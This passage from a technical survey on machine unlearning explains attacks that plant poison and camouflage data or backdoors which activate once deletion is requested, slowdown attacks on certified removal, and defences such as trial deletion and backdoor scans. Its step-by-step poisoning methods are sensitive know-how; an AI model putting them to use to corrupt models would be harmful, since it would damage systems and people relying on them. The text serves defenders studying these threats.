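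- **A limited supply.** Each deletion uses up a spare, so an attacker with enough requests could exhaust them.

Healing often restored the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one approximate method reduced accuracy to 66.8% after 25 deletions, and healing raised it to 91.4%, slightly above full retraining. But the extra training may account for most of the recovery. Training on the retain set alone, without replacements, gave the best result in two of six cases. Under the most severe attack on MNIST, the longer version of healing with similar replacements reached 87.7%, while healing with random replacements reached 92.7%. An operator should try a few extra passes over the retain set before giving up 30% of its data.

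### Separating lost data from algorithm error

To choose a remedy, an operator needs to know why a deletion did harm. Let θ₀ be the original model, θ_r the model after full retraining on the retain set, and θ_u the unlearned model. For any measure of harm J,

$$J(\theta_u) - J(\theta_0) = \underbrace{J(\theta_r) - J(\theta_0)}_{\text{lost data}} + \underbrace{J(\theta_u) - J(\theta_r)}_{\text{algorithm}}.$$

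The operator can measure both parts as follows.

1. Decide how many records, and which ones, a single requester or group could plausibly control.
2. Draw several random forget sets from those records. Then use the scores above to find harmful sets of the same size, run the actual unlearning method on the best candidates, and keep the worst.
3. For every forget set, unlearn it from the deployed model, and separately retrain from scratch on the same retain set. Repeat both with different random seeds.
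4. Retrain a few times without deleting anything, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Compare the two parts for random and chosen sets. Besides overall accuracy, measure accuracy by class, robustness to small changes in the input, and calibration.

Jasiorski and colleagues came close to this test in their MNIST experiments. They deleted either 25 pictures of the digit seven or the 25 pictures on which the model's outputs were worst. The original model was 99.02% accurate. The form of Fisher unlearning they used adds scaled noise to the weights. The unlearned models' accuracies are averages over five runs, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

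| Method | Pictures deleted | Full retraining | Unlearned | Lost data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 25 sevens | 98.87% | 90.89% | 0.15 | 7.98 |
| Influence | 25 worst | 98.72% | 10.89% | 0.30 | 87.83 |
| Fisher | 25 sevens | 98.87% | 84.28% | 0.15 | 14.59 |
| Fisher | 25 worst | 98.72% | 82.37% | 0.30 | 16.35 |

Losing the data did almost no harm in either case, so the unlearning algorithms caused nearly all the damage. Fisher unlearning was bad for both sets, so it is unsuitable even if every requester is honest. The influence update was tolerable for the sevens but disastrous for the chosen pictures, which is the pattern an attacker would look for.

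The size of the collapse needs confirmation, though. The influence formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign to the standard one and doesn't divide by N. If the code uses this formula, the result is weak evidence about correct influence updates. The paper also reports that one of the five runs scored 11.71%, which makes its reported standard deviation of 21 points impossibly large for that average.

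Settings can matter as much as the choice of records. When Jasiorski and colleagues deleted a random 5% of CIFAR-10 with the influence update, accuracy ranged from 16% to 88% depending on the settings. An operator should therefore choose the settings it will use in practice before searching for harmful sets of deletions, and repeat the test whenever those settings change.

If most of the harm comes from the algorithm, the operator can switch methods or use full retraining for requests with high scores. If most of it comes from the lost data, a better algorithm won't help, and the operator has to replace the data or accept the damage. If the algorithm's share of the harm is negative, the method may have left some of the data's influence in place, which is the same doubt that SCRUB raised.

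## Looking for planted data that does harm once part of it is deleted

In camouflaged poisoning, an attacker plants poison and camouflage data, then has the camouflage deleted. Nearly all the harm comes from the loss of the deleted data, and neither an identity check nor a lookup stops the attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack. It built on the work of Marchant and colleagues, who planted data to slow deletion, but used planted data to change the model's predictions instead.

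### How deletion releases the poison

Suppose a photo service uses a model to block unacceptable pictures, and each part of the training data contributes to a picture's score. The model blocks the picture if the total is positive. For one unacceptable picture, the honest data contributes +1.0, the poison −1.5 and the camouflage +1.5.

1. The attacker uploads the poison and the camouflage. The total is 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.5 = +1.0, the same as with honest data alone.
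2. The operator trains the model and tests it. The model blocks the picture, so the tests find nothing wrong.
3. At a time of their own choosing, the attacker asks the operator to delete the camouflage.
4. The operator retrains on the remaining data. The total is now 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model lets the picture through.

Real networks don't add up scores this neatly, but the example shows why faithful retraining completes the attack. A method that removed only half of the camouflage's influence would still give the correct answer, with a score of +0.25, but only because it hadn't fully carried out the deletion request.

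The attacker also chooses when the attack takes effect. In an example from Di and colleagues, the attacker waits until shortly before an election, then makes a moderation system approve a damaging picture of a politician.

### Clean-label attacks on a single picture

In the experiments, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen picture, for example by labeling a certain deer as a bird. The planted pictures keep their correct labels, which makes this a clean-label attack. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so someone checking the data would see ordinary birds and deer. The attacker must know the model's architecture and be able to compute gradients on a trained model, for instance by training one on the same data.

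The method is called gradient matching. The attacker alters bird pictures so that training on them also teaches the model to call the deer a bird. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the deer picture with the label "bird", and g_p the sum of the gradients of the altered bird pictures with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the pictures to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

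which is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Matching them at every stage of training would take too much computation, so the attacker matches them only at the weights of a model trained on clean data. The camouflage consists of deer pictures altered in the same way, except that g_t now uses the correct label "deer" and the weights come from a model trained on clean data plus poison.

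Some simple two-class models allow an easier kind of camouflage. If the loss is linear, adding a second copy of every poison record with the opposite label cancels the poison exactly. But one label in each pair is wrong, and an operator can find the pairs by looking for identical pictures with different labels.

On CIFAR-10, Di and colleagues used 300 poison and 300 camouflage pictures, each set making up 0.6% of the training data, and fully retrained the model after the deletion. They ran the attack five times on each network. The second column of the table counts the runs in which the model misclassified the target after the deletion. The last column counts the runs in which the whole attack worked, meaning the model also classified the target correctly before the deletion.

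| Network | Wrong after deletion | Wrong after deletion, right before |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The poison worked in 24 of 30 runs, but the camouflage hid it in only 14 of those. (The table uses the paper's detailed results, which give a lower figure for ResNet-34 than its text does.) In the other 10 runs, where the camouflage failed, the model already misclassified the target before any deletion, as in ordinary poisoning. Overall accuracy doesn't help detect the attack. On ResNet-18, it was 82.1% with clean data, 81.8% with poison and camouflage, and 81.9% after the deletion.

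Imagenette and Imagewoof are ten-class subsets of ImageNet with about 9,000 training pictures each. About 600 poison and 600 camouflage pictures therefore made up roughly 13% of the data, and accuracy varied by up to 7 points. On Imagenette, the whole attack worked in 25% of runs with VGG-16 and 20% with ResNet-18. On Imagewoof, it worked in about 38% of runs with ResNet-18. These figures are rough, since not all of them are consistent with the five runs the paper reports.

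The attacker needs about as much camouflage as poison. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, 0.5% camouflage hid the poison in 40% of the cases where the poison worked, while 1% or 1.5% hid it in 80%. In these tests, the poison worked as often when the attacker split a 2% budget evenly between poison and camouflage as when the whole budget went to poison. But the samples are very small, and in two tests with the same network and budget, the camouflage succeeded 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

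Di and colleagues argue that low success rates are no real obstacle, because an attacker can try the attack locally ten times with different random seeds and deploy a version that worked. This would raise a success rate of 20% to about 90%, assuming the operator's model behaves like the attacker's. In their experiments, the seed also determined the target picture, so the results don't show how much repetition helps an attacker with one particular target.

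The attack worked against amnesiac unlearning in two of five runs, but the models were only 72% to 77% accurate, compared with 91% for a clean model, and an operator would notice that drop.

### Backdoors released by deletion

Attacking several pictures at once weakens the method. With ten targets, the poison worked on 21% of them, and the camouflage had hidden it in only 15% of those cases. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker because it works on any input that contains the trigger.

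Zhang, Sun and colleagues published an early version of this attack in 2023. According to *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), the attacker plants poison and "mitigation" records without access to the model's internals, then has the mitigation records deleted step by step, so that the backdoor gradually appears. Some of the planted labels are wrong, so an operator who checks labels may find them. Later attacks dropped some of the remaining requirements.

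*Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who plants no data and has contributed only ordinary pictures. The attacker searches jointly for a set of their own pictures to delete and a trigger that will work on the unlearned model. An attacker who owned 10% of CIFAR-10 and deleted 2.1% of the training set reached an attack success rate of 72.3% under the first-order method, while accuracy fell from 91.0% to 87.1%. With half of the data, the success rate was 92.3%, but accuracy fell to 78.9%.

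It is unclear how much of this the deletions caused. The attacker optimised both the trigger and the deletions. The comparison attack used a random trigger and random deletions, and succeeded about 2% of the time. An optimised trigger might have worked on the original model too, and an operator repeating the test can check this by trying the same trigger on the model before the deletion.

In the second attack, the attacker chooses a trigger in advance and plants a few correctly labelled pictures that contain it. The attacker can choose the trigger more freely, but the backdoor is poorly hidden. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 37.4% of the time before any deletion.

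*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that requires no access to the model and no data beyond the attacker's own. The camouflage consists of pictures that contain the trigger and a little random noise but have correct labels, so the model gets conflicting evidence about what the trigger means. Averaged over four triggers, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.1% without camouflage, 17.9% with it, and 99.3% after exact unlearning of the camouflage. On a set of traffic signs, the three figures were 97.6%, 6.6% and 96.5%. Of all the backdoor results, these are the clearest evidence that exact unlearning fully restores the backdoor.

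The attack takes a lot of data, though. The attacker plants five camouflage pictures for every poison picture, and the number of poison pictures depends on the trigger. For CIFAR-10, the attacker has to add between 3,000 and 30,000 pictures to the 50,000 clean ones. The poison pictures also have wrong labels.

Arazzi and colleagues put the trigger into pictures from the target class and from other classes, all with correct labels, so the model learns only a weak link between trigger and target. The attacker then asks the operator to unlearn the clean versions of the triggered pictures from the other classes. Because the request contains only unaltered pictures, a filter that looks for suspicious ones would find none. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after unlearning ranged from 78.2% to 92.7% across five approximate methods. Before unlearning, it was 28.3% according to one table in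 the paper and 39.1% according to another.

Full retraining would probably stop this attack, because the triggered pictures from the other classes would stay in the retain set and keep suppressing the backdoor. A lookup needs some care, because if it matches a clean picture to the stored copy with the trigger, the operator deletes the copy that was keeping the backdoor weak.

In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) limit the attacker to supplying correctly labelled pictures and requesting deletion only of those the operator trained on. The attacker uses a local imitation of the operator's training and unlearning to train one neural network that produces the trigger and another that produces the camouflage. Under the first-order method, the attack's success rate rose from 12.7% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.4% to 82.1% on ten ImageNet classes. When Zhao,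 Li and colleagues ran the attack by Arazzi and colleagues under similar restrictions, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 21.3% to 39.5%.

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 that plant data.

| Attack | Pictures planted | Unlearning method | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, attacker owns 10% of the data | 500 | First-order | 37.4% | 58.4% |
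| Liu and colleagues, attacker owns 50% of the data | 500 | First-order | 37.4% | 86.3% |
| Alam and colleagues | 3,000 to 30,000 | Exact | 17.9% | 99.3% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | About 2,500 | Five approximate methods | 28.3% | 78.2% to 92.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2,000 | First-order | 12.7% | 87.9% |

The unlearning method itself probably causes much of the effect in the last row. The first-order method used there is gradient ascent on the deleted records. The attacker has shaped the camouflage so that its gradient points the opposite way from the gradient that would teach the backdoor. Gradient ascent on the camouflage therefore moves the model towards the backdoor as well as removing the protection. This could explain why deleting 250 of the 1,500 camouflage pictures was enough. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell by 10 points, which should worry an operator but does not point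 to an attack, because unlearning the same number of clean pictures caused a similar drop.

Zhao and colleagues report an equally strong effect under sharded training with two shards, where the attack's success rate rose from 8.9% to 89.0%. This result is hard to explain. Exact unlearning of 250 camouflage pictures leaves 1,250 of them alongside 500 poison pictures. In another of their tests, the attack's success rate was only 21.8% on a model trained from the start with 1,000 camouflage pictures, and 35.1% on one trained with 250. Retraining with 1,250 should therefore give a rate of roughly 13% to 22%, unless the deleted pictures suppressed the attack far more than the others did. The result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it as evidence about exact unlearning.

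### Injected nodes in graph neural networks

A graph neural network learns from linked records, such as accounts in a social network. Each account is a node and each friendship is an edge, and the prediction for a node depends partly on its neighbours. Deleting an account also removes its edges, which directly changes the data the model uses for other people.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, describe an attacker who adds a few nodes to the training graph and later asks the operator to delete all of them. The attacker knows the graph, which may be public, but sees neither the model nor its predictions. To design the nodes, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its predictions in place of the missing labels, and imitates unlearning with gradient updates. Accuracy must stay normal while the nodes are in the graph, fall when the operator unlearns them, and not fall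 much when other people delete their accounts. Zhang, Wang and Wang report that small requests of this kind can reduce accuracy substantially.

In this attack, deleting the injected nodes leaves the original graph as the retain set, so full retraining gives a normal model. The harm comes entirely from errors in approximate unlearning, as it did with the condensed images of Ma and colleagues, so comparing the unlearned model with a fully retrained one will reveal it. Some graph methods divide the graph into parts and retrain only the affected ones, which should also avoid most of the problem.

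### Filtering data at intake

The best time to stop these attacks is before training, but filters have little to detect in clean-label data. Di and colleagues compared the internal features of planted and clean images in one successful attack and found similar distributions, so filters that remove outliers would probably miss the planted images. They add that other researchers have since found a defence against gradient matching that might also work against their attack.

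Tests of actual filters had similar results. Liu and colleagues tried two methods for finding poisoned training data, but the attack still had a high success rate. Cognitive distillation, which looks for the small part of a picture that determines the model's answer, removed some of the pictures that Arazzi and colleagues had planted. On CIFAR-10, this only reduced the attack's success rate after deletion from 92.7% to 88.6%.

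Checking labels is more promising against the attack in *ReVeil*, because its poison pictures are all mislabelled. An operator could have people inspect the labels on a sample of each large contributor's records. Nobody seems to have tested this against camouflaged attacks, and it would not find clean-label versions of them.

An operator could also limit how much data each account contributes. With a limit of 50 pictures per account on CIFAR-10, the attack by Di and colleagues would need 12 accounts, the one by Zhao and colleagues 40, and the smallest version of *ReVeil* 60. No experiment has tested such a limit, and its value depends on how hard it is to open accounts. If the operator collects pictures from the open web, there may be no accounts to limit.

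### Trial deletion of each contributor's data

Before releasing a model, an operator could check for planted data by deleting each contributor's data as a test, retraining, and comparing the result with the original model. This is only a proposal, and it is easy to run the check in a way that misses the planted data.

If one account holds both the poison and the camouflage, deleting everything from that account leaves the honest score at +1.0. Deleting a random half of the records doesn't expose the poison either, because it removes about half of the poison and half of the camouflage, and the rest still cancels out. The trial deletion has to separate the poison from the camouflage. In the attacks by Di, Alam and Zhao and their colleagues, all the poison has the same label, while all or nearly all of the camouflage has other labels. The operator can therefore keep the contributor's records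 with one label, delete the rest, and repeat this for every label. When the operator keeps the poison's label, only the poison is left and the score falls to −0.5.

The operator also has to choose the right test data, since accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes. For backdoors, the deleted records may be the best test. The camouflage pictures in *ReVeil* contain the trigger, so a model retrained without them should put most of them into the attacker's chosen class. After an honest deletion, the model should still classify most of the deleted pictures correctly, and its mistakes should be spread over several classes. Alam and colleagues suggest a similar defence, which is to examine the records in a request and the model's outputs, but they did not test it.

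This test would probably miss the attack in *Hidden Poison*, because the model would still classify the deleted deer pictures as deer and only its prediction for the target picture would change. To find that change, the operator would have to compare predictions on a large collection of real inputs. Retraining changes some predictions by chance, so the operator would need to train several times with and without the deleted data and look for inputs whose predicted label changes every time. This comparison would also miss the attack if the target picture isn't in the collection.

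Trying every contributor in advance would take 10,000 training runs for an operator with 1,000 contributors and 10 labels. At 45 minutes each, the time Di and colleagues needed for a small CIFAR-10 model, that is 7,500 hours on one graphics processor. Influence estimates take less computation, but they are least reliable for the records with the most influence. An operator can restrict the advance trials to its largest contributors and check everyone else when a request arrives. If it handles requests by full retraining, the check adds little computation because the operator has to train the new model anyway. The operator should run the deleted records through the new model before erasing them, and keep the old model in service until the check is complete, within the legal deadline.

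Trial deletion is much weaker when the attacker uses several accounts. Suppose the attacker divides the camouflage equally among three accounts. Deleting any one of them leaves a score of +0.5, and the answer stays correct. Deleting two brings the score to 0, and deleting the third brings it to −0.5. Among 1,000 contributors there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, so the operator cannot try them all. It can try groups of accounts that seem related, such as those opened at about the same time or those that uploaded similar pictures.

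### Deleting all of a contributor's data together

When someone asks for some of their records to be deleted, the operator could also leave the rest of that person's records out of the next training run. If the attacker used a single account, this removes the poison along with the camouflage, and the score stays at +1.0. The operator doesn't have to recognise the attack or prove bad intent. It is generally free to stop training on someone's data, and the person can keep the remaining pictures in their account.

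None of the experiments tested this rule either. Its main drawback is the loss of good data, since if a user deleted one picture out of 300, the other 299 would also be removed from the training set. An operator could apply the rule only when a request covers many records, or when the check on the deleted records gives a suspicious result. The operator also has to remove the extra records by full retraining or sharded training, because approximate unlearning of even more data introduces its own errors.

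The rule fails if the attacker keeps the poison and the camouflage in separate accounts, as does a policy of offering only complete deletion. The rule also doesn't stop the graph attack, where the attacker wants everything deleted.

### Scanning for backdoors after every deletion

A backdoor scan examines the trained model or its answers for signs of a trigger. Alam and colleagues tested three scans:

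- STRIP blends an input with other pictures and measures how much the prediction varies. A trigger tends to keep it constant.
- Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that moves inputs from every class into one class.
- Beatrix looks for unusual relationships among the network's internal features.

All three detectors found the simplest of the four triggers on CIFAR-10 when there was one camouflage picture for every poison picture, but missed it when there were three or four. Some of the misses were narrow. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm at an anomaly score of 2, and the score fell from 2.12 to 1.77. Beatrix's score fell from 31.76 to 7.01, just below its threshold of 7.38. Lower thresholds would have caught both, but would presumably have raised more false alarms.

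These scans were run only before the deletion, while camouflage was suppressing the backdoor. After exact unlearning, the model is an ordinary backdoored model, the kind the scans were designed to find. Scanning again after each deletion should therefore work much better against *ReVeil* than scanning once before release, but this still needs testing.

Other backdoors may be harder to find. Neural Cleanse never identified the right class in the experiments of Arazzi and colleagues, perhaps because they had spread the trigger over several classes. I-BAU, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input without trying to find the trigger, worked better. It reduced the attack's success rate after deletion on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 59.4%, which is still far too high. Zhao and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are seldom active on clean pictures. The released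 backdoor survived until the pruning had seriously damaged the model's accuracy. No scan for triggers will find the attack in *Hidden Poison*, because that attack doesn't use a trigger.

Unlike the other checks, a scan doesn't depend on who owned the data, so splitting it among accounts helps the attacker less. The attacker can still spread the deletions over many requests so the backdoor grows a little with each one. The operator should therefore compare each scan with scans of both the first released model and the most recent one. Handling requests in batches reduces the number of scans. If a scan finds a backdoor, the operator can temporarily return to the previous model, then retrain without any remaining data from recent requesters and accounts that seem connected to them.

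## Limiting the computing cost an attacker can force

Several of the checks described so far end in full retraining. Most operators can retrain only rarely, so an attacker who forces frequent retraining can overload a deletion service without changing any of the model's predictions. Researchers have studied these slowdown attacks mainly on certified removal, in which the operator makes updates that need little computation until a running error bound grows too large, then retrains.

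### How certified removal decides when to retrain

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo and colleagues give an algorithm for linear models such as logistic regression, which multiply each feature of a record by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights θ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \ell(\theta^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \right) + b^\top \theta.$$

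Here ℓ is the loss on a record with features x_i and label y_i, and λ controls regularisation, which penalises large weights. Before training, the operator draws b, a vector of random noise with standard deviation σ.

The noise hides small errors left by later updates. Suppose only one patient in a dataset has a certain rare disease, and the model has a separate weight for that disease. If no noise were added, full retraining without this patient would set the weight to exactly zero, so an update that left it at 0.001 would reveal that the patient had been in the data. With noise, retraining also gives the weight a small random value, so 0.001 reveals very little.

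When a deletion request arrives, the operator does the following:

1. It computes the gradient g of the deleted record's loss, including that record's share of the penalty, and the Hessian H of the loss on the remaining records. The proposed change to the weights is Δθ = H⁻¹g.
2. It increases the error bound β, which starts at zero after training:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \|X\|\, \|\Delta\theta\|\, \|X \Delta\theta\|.$$

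3. It compares β with the threshold

$$\beta_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{\sigma \epsilon}{\sqrt{2 \ln(3/(2\delta))}}.$$

4. If β is no larger than the threshold, it applies the change. Otherwise it retrains from scratch with new noise and resets β to zero.

X is the matrix of the remaining records' features, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The constant γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change, and is 1/4 for logistic regression. The gradient of the training objective is zero at the best weights for the remaining data, but usually not quite zero after an update. Its length, called the gradient residual, measures the error, and β is an upper bound on this residual.

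The retrain interval is the number of deletions a system handles with low-compute updates before it fully retrains the model. With ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, the threshold for β is about 2.28. If each deletion adds 0.017 to β, the interval is about 130.

Guo and colleagues also proved a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the particular records. In their tests it was several orders of magnitude higher than the data-dependent bound, so an operator using it would have to retrain far more often. The data-dependent bound makes certified removal practical, but an attacker who supplies data can influence it.

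### Planting records that are expensive to delete

Marchant and colleagues designed their attack to make Δθ as large as possible. For a given direction of change, the increase in β grows with the square of the length of Δθ, so a record that moves the weights twice as far uses up four times as much of the error budget.

The attacker starts with ordinary records and keeps their labels. The attacker uses an estimate of the trained model to calculate how deleting these records would change the weights, then adjusts the features to make that change larger. After each adjustment, the attacker brings the features back within a fixed distance of the originals so that the records still look normal. Ten rounds were enough, and a fast version took less than nine seconds on one GPU.

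The main experiments used Binary-MNIST, about 12,000 images of handwritten threes and eights. The attacker altered 20 images and had them deleted one at a time. The total change to each image was at most equivalent to turning 39 of its 784 pixels from black to white. The retrain interval, averaged over 100 runs, fell from 132 to 8.15. Each deletion therefore added about 0.25 to β instead of 0.017, which suggests that it moved the weights nearly four times as far. Test accuracy before the deletions was 95.4% with or without the altered images.

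Less visible changes had a smaller effect. When each pixel could change by at most 5% of its range, the interval was 82, and at 10% it was 49. With no limit it fell to about 3.5, but the images no longer looked like digits.

Attackers do not need other users' data. In the grey-box test, the attacker knew the type of model but prepared the planted images on substitute data. The interval was 7.88, compared with 8.15 for the white-box attacker. On the full MNIST dataset, it was 19.0 for the grey-box attacker and 18.5 for the white-box attacker. The substitute data was the official test set, which closely resembles the training set, so an attacker with a poorer substitute might do worse.

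A requester might achieve part of the same effect without planting poisoned records. Guo and colleagues found that the size of the update varies greatly between ordinary images and is largest for oddly shaped threes and eights. An attacker who owns many records could request deletion of the most unusual ones first, though nobody appears to have measured how much this would shorten the interval.

### What the attack costs the operator

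If a cheap update costs 1 unit, full retraining costs c units and the retrain interval is I, the average cost of a deletion is

$$\frac{I + c}{I + 1}.$$

With c = 1,000, the average on Binary-MNIST rises from about 8.5 units to about 110. The next table shows the same calculation for all four datasets that Marchant and colleagues tested. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the last dataset contains smartphone sensor readings for six activities, such as walking.

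| Dataset | Interval, honest | Interval, attack | Cost per deletion, honest | Cost per deletion, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 15 | 52 |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 8.5 | 110 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 9.3 | 26 |
| Smartphone activity | 42.2 | 8.95 | 24 | 101 |

The interval fell by 67% to 94%, while initial accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, so an operator who checks only accuracy will miss the attack. The operator should also record how much each deletion adds to β and which account requested it. The algorithm already calculates the amount added to β, so recording it takes almost no extra work.

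These intervals measure only the time until the first retraining. In a longer test on Binary-MNIST, the attacker planted 500 images and deleted them all. The share of deletions that triggered retraining rose from 0.66% to 7.69%, which raised the average computation per deletion from 7.6 to 78 units. Retraining became more frequent as the deletions went on. Marchant and colleagues think this is because the attacker had prepared the images for a model trained without them, and the operator's model came to resemble that one.

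The figure of 1,000 units is a round number based on Marchant and colleagues' statement that retraining is three orders of magnitude slower than an update. Guo and colleagues measured 15.6 seconds for training and 0.04 seconds for a deletion on the threes and eights, a ratio of 390. At that ratio, the average amount of computation rises from about 4 units to about 44. The ratio was about 260 for a scene classifier and 880 for a film-review classifier.

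The damage in these experiments was small in absolute terms. The 38 or so retrainings in the longer test would take about ten minutes in total, at 15.6 seconds each. The attack would matter much more for a model that takes days to train, but the certified algorithm Marchant and colleagues attacked works only for linear models, which usually train quickly. The results are good evidence that an attacker can eliminate most of the computing time that certified removal saves, but weaker evidence that this would disrupt a real service.

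An attacker can force at most one full retraining per request, plus the wasted update. An operator with enough computing power to retrain for every request is at little risk from this attack, but it doesn't need certified removal either.

### Requests aimed at sharded training

Sharded training has no error bound for an attacker to inflate, but the computation needed for a deletion depends on where the record is. An attacker who spreads requests over many shards forces more retraining only if the operator handles the requests in batches. An operator that handles them one at a time retrains at most one model per request.

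The slice matters too. Suppose each shard has R slices and every training stage makes the same number of passes over its data. Deleting a record in slice j then costs the following share of the work of training that shard's model:

$$1 - \frac{j(j-1)}{R(R+1)}.$$

With 50 slices, deleting a record from the last slice takes about 4% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch, which matches the best-case speedup of (R + 1)/2 that Bourtoule and colleagues give for R slices. Deleting a record from the first slice takes 100%. The average for a random slice is 67%, so an attacker who always targets the first slice increases the computation by only about half. This is far less than the thirteenfold increase on Binary-MNIST, but the attacker doesn't need to craft any data.

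An attacker who wants to target early slices has to know or guess which records are in them. Random placement prevents guessing. If the operator puts new data into new slices, guessing is easy, because the oldest records then take the most computation to delete. Operators can also reduce computation by putting the records people are most likely to delete in late slices, as Zhang and colleagues explain. But an attacker could exploit this by behaving like someone who will never ask for deletion, so that the operator puts their records in early slices.

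An operator can limit the effect of batched requests by keeping all of an account's records in the same shard. One account can then force the operator to retrain at most one model per batch, however many records it deletes. This grouping may make the shards less alike, which could reduce accuracy, and an attacker with many accounts can still force retraining in every shard.

In the version of sharded training that Gupta and colleagues designed for adaptive requesters in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, each record enters each of the S shards independently with probability 1/S. On average a record is in one shard, but it can be in several or in none. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the number of models N that the operator has to retrain for one request. If the requester is nonadaptive, then with probability at least 1 − ξ,

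$$N \le 1 + \sqrt{2 \ln(1/\xi)}.$$

For ξ = 0.0001 the right-hand side is about 5.3, so the bound implies that the operator will have to retrain more than five models at most once in 10,000 requests. The printed bound is slightly too low because of a slip in the proof. With 20 shards, the actual probability of retraining more than five models is about 0.00033, or roughly once in 3,000 requests. An operator can instead calculate it directly from the binomial distribution.

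The bound for adaptive requesters is looser because they might have found out which records are in the most shards. It grows with the number of records, but very slowly. Among 12,000 records in 20 shards, about 900 are in three or more shards and about four are in six or more. An attacker who could identify those 900 records could submit a few hundred requests and make the operator retrain at least three models for each, instead of one on average.

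This scheme has two other drawbacks. With 20 shards, about 36% of the records are in no shard, so the models train on less data. The operator must also limit how much its published predictions reveal about the random split, and each prediction uses up part of that limit. Heavy prediction traffic can therefore force full retraining even if nobody requests a deletion.

### Research since 2022

There has been little research on slowdown attacks since *Hard to Forget*. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) and Liu and colleagues both rely only on that paper to describe the attack, and no newer attack of the same kind appears to have been published.

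Some recent papers consider floods of requests with a different aim. *FedUP* (2025) describes participants in shared training who keep triggering unlearning so that the model never settles. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers bursts of requests that make a language model less useful. Both call this denial of service, which usually means overloading a system until others can't use it, but the bursts in *FIT to Forget* damage the model's quality, not the operator's computing budget.

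Marchant and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified unlearning for deep networks "remains elusive". Researchers have since begun to work on it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites a 2024 conference paper called *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. Nobody appears to have tested such methods against slowdown attacks. Before using one, an operator should find out whether its running time depends on the deleted data and what happens when the error exceeds its bound.

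### Models with exact updates

Some models allow exact deletion with a fixed amount of computation, so planted data can't slow deletion down. Marchant and colleagues list linear regression, naive Bayes (which classifies mainly by counting how often features occur in each class) and nearest-neighbour classifiers as examples.

In linear regression with squared error, the curvature of the loss doesn't depend on the weights, so the update is exact. In the earlier apple-price example, the influence update would give exactly €1 if the operator used the curvature of the 99 remaining records, as Guo and colleagues do. This update leaves no error to mask, so the operator needs no noise or threshold.

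These models are too simple for many tasks, but an operator can work around this by using a neural network trained on public data to turn each picture or text into a list of features, then training only a simple model on those features. Guo and colleagues did this with logistic regression. An operator could use squared error instead and avoid slowdown attacks altogether, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. The approach works only if nobody can demand deletion from the public data.

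### Methods with a fixed running time

An operator can also choose an unlearning method that always runs for a set number of steps. Marchant and colleagues mention two such methods for neural networks, which are immune to slowdown attacks but have no proven guarantee. They warn that planted data could do other damage, by leaving some of its influence in the model or by making the model unpredictable.

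*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2021) proves limits on the running time of each deletion for convex models, and these limits hold for arbitrarily long sequences of hostile requests. According to Marchant and colleagues, the running time under the paper's strongest definition of unlearning grows at most logarithmically with the number of requests, while the accuracy bounds don't depend on that number. These guarantees are close to what an operator would want, but they don't cover ordinary neural networks, and Marchant and colleagues knew of no experiments with the method.

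For convex losses, the method in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari et al., 2021) can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) of n records with d features, compared with n/d^(1/2) for differential privacy in general. With 10,000 features, and ignoring constant factors, that is a tenth of the records instead of a hundredth. An attacker with many accounts could try to reach this limit.

*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025) reduces the computation needed for deletion by storing less data. Its exact method for linear classification trains on only a selected subset of the records, so deleting a record that the system never used should take almost no computation. In exchange, the guarantee covers only attackers who can see what the system has stored, not those who know all the remaining data. A slowdown attacker would presumably try to plant records that the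 system selects, but it is unclear how well that would work.

### Stronger regularisation and more noise

Strong regularisation makes a model less sensitive to individual records, and more noise raises the threshold for retraining. Marchant and colleagues tested both on Binary-MNIST. The accuracy in the table is for honest data before any deletion.

| Noise σ | Regularisation λ | Accuracy | Interval, honest | Interval, attack |
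|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 96.2% | 3.58 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 96.8% | 5.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 95.8% | 16.4 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 188 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 |
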